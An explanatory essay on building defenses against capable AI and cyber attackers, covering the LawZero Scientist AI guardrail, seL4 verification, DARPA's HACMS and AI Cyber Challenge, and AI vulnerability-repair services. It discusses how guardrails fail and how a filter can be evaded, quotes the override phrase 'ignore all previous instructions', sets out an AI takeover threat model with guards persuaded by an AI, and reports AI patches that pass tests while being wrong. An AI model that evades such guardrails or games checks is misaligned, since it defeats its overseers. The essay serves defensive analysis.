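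This rule does not forbid predictions about consequences, and the guardrail depends on them. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm H if it releases the answer, and for the probability if it withholds it. It then compares the log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold).

Negative values count as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the software returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

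In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, but also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, Δ, the increase in log-odds, would be about 3.75. Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to small risks. An increase of only 0.2 percentage points, from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, gives a Δ of about 1.1.

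Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, one that systematically underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They prove that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof requires little more than averaging over the bands, so the result is only as reliable as the estimates of C and R. The paper does not measure either one, but argues that R is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small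 because training never rewards harmful consequences.

Consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a system's behavior, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and its formal version leaves a gap. They imagine a number that goes up or down by one at each step, partly influenced by published forecasts. A Predictor that satisfies the condition has to treat mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways, so it can't push the number toward +10 from both sides. It could still push the number toward zero.

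### Would the guardrail work for defense?

A risk threshold that looks strict for a single action can allow a high total risk over many actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails on a bandit problem, a toy task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain results, some of them fatal. Even a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true probability of harm let the agent die often when the threshold was 0.1, though it almost eliminated deaths at sufficiently low thresholds. Repetition helps to explain this, since an agent that takes 20 actions, each with a 10 percent risk of death, has only a 12 percent chance of surviving them all. A cyber defender might take a thousand actions in a day, and if each had a one in a thousand risk of harm, the chance of a day without harm would be only 37 percent.

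The same experiments tested a guardrail that used the most pessimistic theory still judged plausible. It usually overestimated the danger, but when its settings ruled out too many theories, it usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions. Caution therefore depends on not ruling out unlikely theories, which also means blocking more harmless actions.

Blocking an action is a good response only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues say their analysis assumes this, and that cases where abstaining is risky need separate treatment. Defense consists largely of such cases. Suppose intruders are inside a hospital's network, and there is a 20 percent chance that they will harm a patient if nobody responds. Disconnecting some of the computers would reduce the risk to 5 percent. The 2025 guardrail, with a threshold of 1 percent, would block this and leave patients in greater danger.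 The 2026 version compares the action with doing nothing and would allow it. But it would also allow a countermeasure with a 19 percent risk, so a veto can't replace the search for a good response.

The safety theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, but many defensive jobs can fail through a single error, such as a guard admitting one attacker. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument does not cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. The theorem does not cover adversarial queries either, and an intelligent attacker would try them. LawZero expects an attacker who writes "ignore all previous instructions" to fail, because the Predictor would treat the text as a record that somebody wrote those words. That is plausible, but an attacker could also tamper with a camera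 or a log file. The design treats direct measurements as facts, so a forged measurement might be more dangerous than an instruction like that one.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects to filtering a powerful AI with a weaker one, and offers proofs that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt. Intuitively, an attacker can disguise a request as a puzzle that the powerful system has the resources to solve but the filter does not. This applies most directly to filters that see only the prompt, whereas Scientist AI would also examine the proposed action. Even so, Bengio accepts the underlying point. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors.

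The 2025 paper then asks why anyone would keep the untrusted agent if an equally capable Scientist AI were available at a similar cost. One reason is that the Predictor does nothing on its own, so something else has to propose and carry out actions. LawZero would do this with separate code that people can inspect. But a short loop could query the Predictor for the countermeasure most likely to stop an attack, carry it out, check the result and repeat. The loop and the Predictor together would be an agent, even if the Predictor had no goals. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantees do not rule out such uses. The defender would still benefit, because the goal would be written in the loop, where people could read it and limit the time and the permitted actions.

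The impossibility paper also argues that the only way to judge some actions is to try them. For example, perhaps nobody knows whether shutting down an old server will stop a hospital's ventilators. An honest Predictor would report its uncertainty, and the guardrail would probably block the shutdown. A defender who needed to know would have to run an experiment, perhaps on a copy of the network, and a person or another service could do that.

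LawZero has not yet shown a working Scientist AI. In one experiment from LawZero's list of its research, ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations and identify the sentence where this happened, often with perfect accuracy. This result is little evidence of whether the Predictor would be honest or its guardrail effective. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that the immediate aim is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because dangerous capabilities were arriving sooner than he had expected. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work (LawZero, 2026).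 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the organization plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

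## Can defenses be built in advance so that nothing has to chase the attacker?

Defenders design patrol schedules and guardrails on the assumption that an attack remains possible, but builders can sometimes remove that possibility. If a vault has no windows, the defender doesn't need a program to predict which window a burglar will choose. In Ashby's terms, the wall absorbs variety that the defender's responses would otherwise have to match. If builders could close off most of an intelligent attacker's options this way, the defender would have much less to predict and adapt to.

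### A kernel with a proof

Defenses built in advance have gone furthest in software, because programs are precise enough for people to prove theorems about them. In formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of what a program should do, then prove that the code meets it. A computer checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, which testing usually can't do. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, so testers can try almost none of them.

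Drexler's example, seL4, is a microkernel, the core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It keeps programs in separate areas of memory and controls which of them may communicate. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain of proofs about its roughly 10,000 lines of C code. The central theorem is a refinement, which means that every behavior of the code is one that the specification allows:

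behaviors(code) ⊆ behaviors(specification).

If the specification never allows one program to overwrite another's data without permission, the code never allows it either. Other proofs show that the specification enforces the access rules. For some processors, there is also a proof that the binary instructions match the C code, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate the result.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted. The hardware must work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) must be right, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must leave the kernel in a sound state. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well-behaved. The proof that secrets don't leak also leaves out timing channels, through which a program learns something by measuring how long an operation takes,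 much as a listener outside a door can tell a long password from a short one. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists protection against timing channels, and a proof for processors with several cores, as work in progress.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since engineers completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers did find defects in the start-up code, the assumptions about hardware, and versions of the kernel that have no proof. That contrast is better evidence than the project's own count alone, since the same organization maintains all this code.

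### Memory-safe languages

Most programs don't need a full proof, and a measure that takes much less work removes one of the most common vulnerabilities. In 2011, the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage used a song file to take over a car. The song played normally on a PC, but on the car's CD player, extra data in the file overflowed the memory reserved for it and let the researchers run their own code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes this and several similar attacks.

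A memory-safe programming language either rejects a program that could overflow a buffer or stops the program before the overflow happens. The programmer doesn't have to prove anything by hand, so the method works for any amount of code. But the guarantee is weak, since a memory-safe banking program can still send money to the wrong account. Other tools fall between memory-safe languages and full proofs. Facebook's Infer takes less than ten minutes to check a change to the company's apps, but it proves only that two kinds of error are absent.

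### Attacks on verified aircraft

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested these methods in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS). Its researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a memory-safe language that the company Galois created for the purpose. The researchers also proved that the quadcopter would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials.

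They later used seL4 to split the mission computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other ran Linux and some unverified camera software, because few real vehicles will ever have only verified code. Fisher and her co-authors, who managed the program, report these results.

| Target | Red team's access | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Documents and source code | 6 weeks | Serious flaws in every vehicle; the team took control of the quadcopter in flight |
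| Rewritten quadcopter | The same, with wireless attacks only | 6 weeks | No break-in |
| Quadcopter and helicopter with partitions | The same, plus administrator rights in the Linux partition | 6 weeks | No remote break-in, and no escape from the partition |

During one flight of the quadcopter, the red team attacked from inside the Linux partition and destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying normally. DARPA later repeated the test on the helicopter with two pilots aboard, and the attackers again could not break out of their partition.

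This kind of isolation defends against many different attacks with one fixed rule. The red team could run any program in the Linux partition, and the seL4 kernel only had to block access to memory outside that partition, as it would have done for a harmless program. It did not have to recognize the program, predict its next step or learn from it.

DARPA writes that the system has "yet to be successfully hacked". *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report by Draper Laboratory's red team, credits the defenders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says that vulnerabilities remained. One aircraft crossed its geofence, the software boundary meant to keep it within an area. The team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the designers had modeled its braking badly. Communications had weaknesses that the program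 had mostly placed out of scope, and some users believed that the tools guaranteed more than they did. Draper does not say which aircraft crossed its geofence, so DARPA's claim may be true of the helicopter, but it is a poor summary of the program.

The specifications for the geofence and the brakes were wrong, so a better proof would not have fixed either. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must output a list in ascending order. A program that always outputs an empty list satisfies this specification, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof checker can't detect that omission. An attacker who can't violate the proven properties will look for requirements missing from the specification.

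### Limits that intelligence cannot pass

A superintelligent attacker might see far more of these omissions than any red team. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 proposal by Vermeer and Heitzenrater for the research organization RAND, suggests basing security on limits of computation, information and physics that would bind such an attacker too. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not claim that perfect defense is possible. They start with primitives, building blocks grounded in mathematics or physics. Protocols combine the primitives, practices keep the protocols usable, and a threat model states exactly what the attacker can do.

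In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan gains more abilities, up to inventing new physics, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt encryption that resists quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad works as follows. Suppose Alice wants to send the door code 417, and she and Bob share the random key 268. She adds the digits separately and drops any tens, which gives 675. AIvan sees 675, but the key 675 would have produced it from the code 000, and the key 786 would have produced it from 999. Every code has exactly one key that fits, and all keys are equally likely, so

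P(code | 675) = P(code).

AIvan knows no more about the code than before, however intelligent he is. This holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. The encryption protects only secrecy. If AIvan can alter the message on its way, he can change 675 to 775, and Bob will read 517 without noticing the change.

The security of most encryption is less certain. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so an attacker who made 10^30 guesses a second would need more than 10^39 years on average. But a superintelligence might find a mathematical shortcut that makes guessing unnecessary. Cryptographers believe that no such shortcut exists for the best methods, but they haven't proved it.

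AIvan could also ask Alice for the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as side channels and propose that sensitive actions require several people. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each of three guards, and the chances are independent, it will persuade all three in about one of a thousand attempts. An AI that can attack a thousand such sites would therefore probably succeed at least once, but the first guard would refuse in about 900 of the attempts, which should give the defenders plenty of warning. Independence is also doubtful, since one convincing forged order from their director might fool all three guards.

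*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, objects that human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards the report recommends. The Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap (the physical separation of a computer from other networks), and attackers often get around encryption by deceiving people. This is a fair objection to the safeguards as people now use them, but it does not refute the idea of basing security on limits, because Stuxnet did not overcome a physical limit. People had left the gap open to portable drives. The commentary's concern about scale is harder to answer. Weapons, water supplies, power plants and self-driving cars would all need protection, and repeated security reviews could take years, which might be too long if AI improves fast. The commentary also describes one great advantage of hardening, that a hardened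 target resists attack whether the attacker is a rogue AI, a government or a criminal with an open-source model.

Even supporters of the approach expect some attacks to get through. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on RAND's proposal, and its recommendations include physical controls that let people quickly shut down energy infrastructure. Gruetzemacher argues that such measures could let people regain control of an AI, though with extreme losses, in situations where they otherwise never could. People would still have to contain the AI and then neutralize it.

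### The price of a proof

The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine on research and tools. The proof took about two hours of work per line of C. At that rate, proving a system of ten million lines correct would take 11,000 person-years. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods in 2006, and they consider it unlikely that anyone will ever verify all software to this level. They advise developers to verify only the parts on which the rest depends, and to write code and proof together, because existing code is harder to verify.

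AI could change this, and writing proofs suits a bounded service unusually well. A language model receives a theorem and returns a proof, which a separate program accepts or rejects. Nobody has to trust the model, because a sound checker will reject an invalid proof even if the model is hostile. People still have to read the theorem, because a model free to rewrite the specification could prove something worthless.

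Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model that proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. GPT-4 had earlier proved about 27 percent of 340 seL4 theorems, but the two sets differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The researchers kept the human proofs of the test theorems out of the training data, but gave the model the relevant definitions and lemmas that people had already written. Verifying a new kernel would be harder, because somebody would first have to invent its definitions and lemmas. The model has only about 7 billion parameters, so its score doesn't show what the largest models can do. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes another approach to seL4, in which a model proposes each proof step and fixed rules repair its errors.

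Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, report that a leading system, Aleph, proved 94 percent of the goals in a benchmark drawn from software verification projects. They also estimate the cost of using AI to verify the seL4 kernel, which has about 70,000 proof goals, or 140,000 counting every version in its history. One existing agent costs an average of $12.60 per problem, which would put the total between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. If a human expert costs $200,000 a year, the original 11 person-years of work would cost $2.2 million, so the saving would be modest.

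This is an extrapolation, and the agent behind the $12.60 figure solved only 54 percent of the problems on one mathematical benchmark. Xu and colleagues' agent was 2.3 to 4.7 times cheaper than Amazon's on problems that both could solve. A similar reduction would bring the lower estimate for seL4 to roughly $190,000 to $390,000. The gain in speed could matter more than the lower price, because thousands of copies of a model can work on separate goals at once and defenders with a short head start need the proofs soon.

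### What still has to run

Building a defense well removes much of its need to adapt, but less of its need to keep running. A geofence, for example, has to compare the aircraft's position with a boundary throughout the flight and override the controls if necessary. It needs standing authority to override them, but it doesn't have to predict or learn anything. Proofs about software need maintenance whenever developers change the code, and a service can handle each change as a separate job.

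Other work requires more judgment. A proof that the quadcopter will act on every valid message it receives doesn't help if an enemy jams the radio. Somebody has to notice the jamming and decide whether the aircraft should continue. If an attack destroys the camera software, somebody has to restore it. Inspectors must check that the hardware still matches the proof's assumptions. When a guard refuses a suspicious request, an investigator has to find out who made it and warn the other sites, or the attacker can keep trying.

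Old software leaves defenders the most work. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on programs that weren't designed to be verified by proof. Isolating such a program can limit the damage from a flaw, but it can't protect the data the program itself must handle. Until these programs are replaced, defenders will have to keep finding and fixing their flaws, preferably before attackers find them.

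## Can software flaws be found and repaired by bounded machines?

Repairing a flaw in existing software is a task with a definite end. A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds a flaw, proves it is real and writes a repair, all without human help. DARPA held contests for such systems in 2016 and 2025, and AI companies now offer services that do similar work.

### One job from start to finish

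A job starts with a target, which can be a whole program or only the lines a developer just changed. The system then looks for an input that makes the program misbehave. The usual method is fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until one causes a crash. A good fuzzer keeps every input that reaches a new part of the code and alters it further, so it gradually gets deeper into the program.

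Fuzzers rarely find inputs that must meet an exact condition. Suppose a program crashes only if a 32-bit number x in the input satisfies 3x + 5 = 3,000,000,005. A fuzzer that tried 1,000 random values a second would need about 50 days on average to find the right one. Symbolic execution finds it almost at once by treating x as an unknown, translating the program's instructions into algebra, and using a solver to get x = 1,000,000,000. But every if-statement can double the number of paths to follow, so a program with 40 of them may have about a trillion paths. Language models can instead read the code, work out what kind of file the program expects, and write a short script that produces one.

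An input that crashes the program is a proof of vulnerability, since anyone can run it and see the crash. A language model then receives the crash report and the surrounding code and proposes a patch. The system rebuilds the program, checks that the input no longer crashes it, and runs the project's own tests to see whether everything else still works. If a check fails, the model receives the error message and proposes another patch. The job ends when a patch passes or the time or money runs out.

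None of these steps requires a model of the attacker. A missing length check is a flaw whether or not anyone would exploit it, and defenders can fix it without knowing who might. Predicting attackers could still help them decide which flaws to fix first.

### Machines that attacked and defended

DARPA (2016) describes its Cyber Grand Challenge, held in August 2016, as the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. Seven systems competed for more than eight hours on software that nobody had analyzed before, in which the organizers had hidden bugs. Each system had to find and patch the flaws in the software it was defending, and exploit its opponents' flaws before they could patch them. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize and an invitation to a contest against human experts. DARPA's program manager, Mike Walker, said it would be shocking if Mayhem finished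 anywhere but last in that contest.

The same machine could attack and defend because both jobs begin with finding a flaw. Once a system finds an input that crashes a program, it can use that input to test a patch or try to develop it into an attack. Limits on time and task therefore do little to stop a malicious client from ordering a harmful job, though they guard against a machine that pursues goals of its own.

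### The 2025 final

In the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, the competing systems did not attack one another. They worked on real open-source programs written in C and Java, such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the contest using the teams' code and the organizers' records. The organizers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that language models could not have seen them in training. The final lasted about 143 hours, and the systems ran without human help. Each of the seven teams could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

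A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two. Delay reduced these points by up to half. Inaccuracy also lowered scores, but a system that got half its answers wrong on a program lost only about 6 percent of its score for that program.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, submitting patches in 45 minutes on average. Other accounts give lower percentages, such as the 77 percent found and 61 percent patched in CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, because the organizers had at first counted 70 planted flaws. With the corrected total of 63, the figures are 86 and 68 percent. DARPA's corrected page mistakenly describes the 68 percent as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified",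 but the teams patched 80 percent of those (43 of 54).

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and 11 patches, all for Java according to CyberScoop. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. By either count, the systems repaired about half or more of the real flaws they found, but the small number of patches for C programs is concerning because much critical software is written in C.

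DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per "competition task", whether or not the task led to a successful repair, and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Zhang and colleagues report that the winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,300 in the final and that 31 of its 37 patches were correct. That is roughly $3,300 per correct patch, including all the spending on searching for flaws and proving they exist.

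### What decided the result

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, scored 392.8 points, nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up. Several members of the winning team helped write the paper, but it attributes most of the gap to stability rather than better methods. Compiling one version of Wireshark took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the strongest rivals. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before the computer that assigned its tasks ran out of memory, and it never recovered.

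Many of the flaws were not especially hard to find or fix. The researchers separately ran ordinary fuzzing, which found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. A simple patching program based on a language model could repair 31. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied these basic methods would have finished in the top three. Language models helped most where an input had to satisfy strict conditions or where the system knew which lines had just changed.

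In the contest, a largely scripted system was at least competitive with one that gave its language models more freedom. Trail of Bits, which came second, divided each problem into fixed steps and used models only where older tools fell short. Theori, which came third, let models direct most of the work. Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits without its penalty for wrong answers, and both earned more points per dollar than Atlantis. Crashes and differences in strategy affected the scores too much for a fair comparison of the designs, so it remains unclear whether giving models more freedom improves a system.

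Wrong patches are a more serious problem than crashes, because they are harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues tested two patching programs on the planted flaws and had experts read the results. Of 110 patches, 46 passed every automatic check but were wrong. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave some pixels the wrong color. Others put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop instead of removing the cause. The two leading systems in the final did better, but between 16 and 21 percent of their patches were wrong. A project's tests are an incomplete specification, so a patch can pass all of them without doing what the programmers wanted. The quadcopter's geofence failed for a similar reason.

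Developers made most of the adaptations between runs. Within a job, a fuzzer builds on its earlier inputs and a patching program learns from its failed attempts. But when a full disk stopped a system during the final, nobody was allowed to repair it. The developers had made their improvements in the year after the semifinal and in three unscored practice rounds. The systems found 37 percent of planted flaws in the semifinal and 86 percent in the final, although the rules, targets and available language models had also changed.

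The final also lacked an intelligent opponent. Nobody studied the systems to learn how to hide flaws from them, and no rival attacked their patches. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future contest in which rivals do attack the patches.

### After the contest

All seven teams published their code, but hardly anyone else could use it. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that every system depended on cloud infrastructure the organizers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. The researchers, some of whom had worked on Atlantis, built a framework, also called OSS-CRS, that can run parts of such systems on one computer. They moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding programs to it in one to about four days of work each. They left out the component that used symbolic execution, which had contributed only 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results in the contest.

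They then ran Atlantis on eight open-source programs, limiting each run to 24 hours and $50 of language-model use. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. The researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to the program's maintainers (the people who look after it). When Chin and colleagues wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded to the other six.

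OSS-CRS limits Atlantis from the outside. All requests to language models pass through a separate program that adds up the cost and rejects any request that would exceed the budget, and the operating system caps the memory and processors. Because these limits don't rely on Atlantis stopping itself, they are much more dependable than instructing the model to be economical, at least as long as the system can't tamper with the software that enforces them.

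### Frontier models as repair services

By 2026, the strongest general models could do much of this work without such elaborate machinery. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and the company found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. The model also built an attack on an open-source encryption library that would have let a criminal run a convincing fake bank website.

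These are the company's own figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details. However, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that the model had rated as serious. They judged 90.6 percent to be real, but only 62.4 percent to be as serious as the model had estimated.

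OpenAI launched a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft use AI agents internally to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to TechInformed. Google has reported flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, but the program's maintainers complained that the reports came without patches.

Anthropic has also built two services on its models. Claude Security scans code that a customer selects, explains what it finds and suggests patches. OSS Scanner scans open-source projects for free if they apply, and emails the findings to their maintainers without human review. The table compares these services with the contest systems.

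| System | Breadth of task | Length of operation | Goal-directedness | Standing authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem in 2016 | Finding, patching and exploiting flaws | Over eight hours | High | Could patch and attack inside a closed testbed |
| Atlantis in the 2025 final | Finding and patching flaws in C and Java | About 143 hours, divided into jobs | High within each job | Could submit answers to the organizers |
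| Atlantis on OSS-CRS | Finding and patching flaws in C and Java | At most 24 hours per program | High within each job | None |
| Claude Security | Finding flaws and suggesting patches | One scan at a time, on a schedule | High within each scan | None |
| OSS Scanner | Finding flaws and, where possible, suggesting patches | One scan at a time, repeated | High within each scan | May email maintainers |

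Chin and colleagues call a cyber reasoning system an "autonomous agent". The description fits because the system chooses its own inputs, reads the results and changes its approach until it has a repair. But it is an agent inside a bounded service, since people choose the target, the budget and the deadline, and it has no reason to look for another program to defend when the job is over.

The scheduled scans also show how short jobs can provide a permanent defense. Anthropic advertises that *Claude Security* provides continuous coverage through repeated scans and promises customers that "Nothing ships without your approval." The service therefore runs indefinitely without authority to change the customer's software, but somebody has to read the patches.

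### Waiting for the maintainers

Machines now find software flaws faster than people can handle the reports. According to Anthropic figures quoted in Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6 percent. Many of the reports were recent, but Anthropic acknowledges that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average.

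The gap between findings and fixes then widened. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, compares Anthropic's public records for September and November. Over the eight weeks between them, the number of findings grew by 11,813, to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15, to 217.

These figures make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Only 0.57 percent of the findings count as fixed, but maintainers can't fix a flaw before they hear about it, and in May Anthropic had reported only a small fraction of its findings to them. The records also miss some fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed. The records also don't cover what the partners did with their own software. Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws in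 Firefox than the 217 repairs that Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, attributes to the whole project. Still, 15 recorded fixes in eight weeks is very few.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner leaves open-source maintainers to check its findings because Anthropic's human reviewers had become a bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports a test in which professionals examined 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. They accepted 85, classed 11 as genuine but already known or duplicated, and rejected one.

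The results for curl were less impressive. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a single automated email on 5 November that announced 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium by the scanner and 44 rated low. Nine days later, the project had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. This does not contradict the earlier test, which covered only findings rated as serious, and ordinary bugs are still flaws. But people had to read every report to find the five vulnerabilities, and Stenberg writes that it has become a challenge to make room for developing curl at all. OSS Scanner may do nothing without asking except send email, but even that can use up the time that defenders are short of.

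AI can also help maintainers work faster. An engineer at the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that a report with a working exploit is quick to verify. When curl began publishing its less serious reports, volunteers started submitting fixes, often with some help from AI. More than 200 people had contributed code by late November, a record for the project, although Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, adds that he now spends more time reviewing their work. Money may also help. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to automate patching.

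Companies that repair their own code move faster. Customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, and Anthropic attributes this largely to their not having to go through volunteers. Much of the delay therefore comes from how people organize the work, and a more capable model would not remove it.

A patch protects nobody until users install it. At the 2025 final, a US health official said that patching a vulnerability in health care can take 491 days on average, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries, because hospitals can't just switch off their machines. By the earlier formula, *u*/(*a* + *u*), attackers who need 30 days to find a working method would have one 94 percent of the time. If two weeks of the 491 days went into writing the patch and a machine cut that to 45 minutes, the figure would still be 94 percent. If writing the patch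 still took two weeks but the hospital installed it a day after it was written, the figure would fall to 33 percent.

This creates pressure to let machines install repairs without human approval. Phones already update themselves overnight, but engineers at the manufacturer have normally reviewed the update. If a hospital installed patches like those of Team Atlanta, the 2025 winner, without review, about one in six would be wrong. Across all seven finalists, about half of the patches were wrong, not counting duplicates. Newer models may do better. A hospital could also limit the damage by trying each patch on a copy of the system, then on a few machines, and automatically restoring the old version if something breaks. The installer would need standing authority to make and undo one kind of change, but not a general instruction to keep the hospital safe.

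## Can a live network be defended by a chain of separate tools?

Intruders may exploit a flaw before a hospital installs the patch, so somebody has to watch the network for them. Large organizations do this in a security operations center, where analysts and software look for intrusions day and night. Most centers already divide this work into separate jobs.

### From event to response

Suppose an intruder has stolen a hospital clerk's password. At 2 a.m. he logs in from abroad, and the hospital's software records the login as one event among perhaps a million that day. A detection rule raises an alert because the clerk has never logged in from that country. In triage, an analyst or a program spends a few minutes checking whether she is on holiday, then closes the alert or passes it on. An investigator searches other records and finds that her account has opened 4,000 patient files. A responder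 disables the account. Afterwards, the team reviews why a password alone was enough to get in.

| Stage | Input | Output | Memory kept | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Activity on computers and the network | A searchable log | Events, often for some months | Store records |
| Detect | Logged events | Alerts | Rules and a profile of normal activity | Raise an alert |
| Triage | One alert and related records | A decision to close it or pass it on | Decisions on similar alerts | Search the log; close alerts |
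| Investigate | An alert that passed triage | An account of what happened, and where | A case file | Search the log; copy evidence |
| Respond | A case file | A contained intrusion | A list of changes, so that staff can undo them | Disable accounts; isolate or restore machines |
| Review | A closed case | New rules and requests for patches | Past cases | Propose changes |

Only the response stage needs the power to change the network, and no stage needs a program that runs for months. A new copy of the program can start for each alert, read what earlier copies wrote down, add its own findings and stop. Triage can still do harm without power over the network, because if it closes a real alert by mistake, nobody may ever look at that alert again.

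### A million events a day

Hostile events are so rare that even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms, as the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are hostile. A detector catches 99 percent of the hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. The chance that an alert is real is then

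P(hostile | alert) = (0.99 × 20) / (0.99 × 20 + 0.001 × 999,980) ≈ 0.019.

That is about 20 true alerts among 1,020. If triage keeps 95 percent of the true alerts and 2 percent of the false ones, about 19 true and 20 false alerts remain, which a few analysts could handle. A single detector would have to raise a false alarm on only one harmless event in 50,000 to match these two weaker filters combined.

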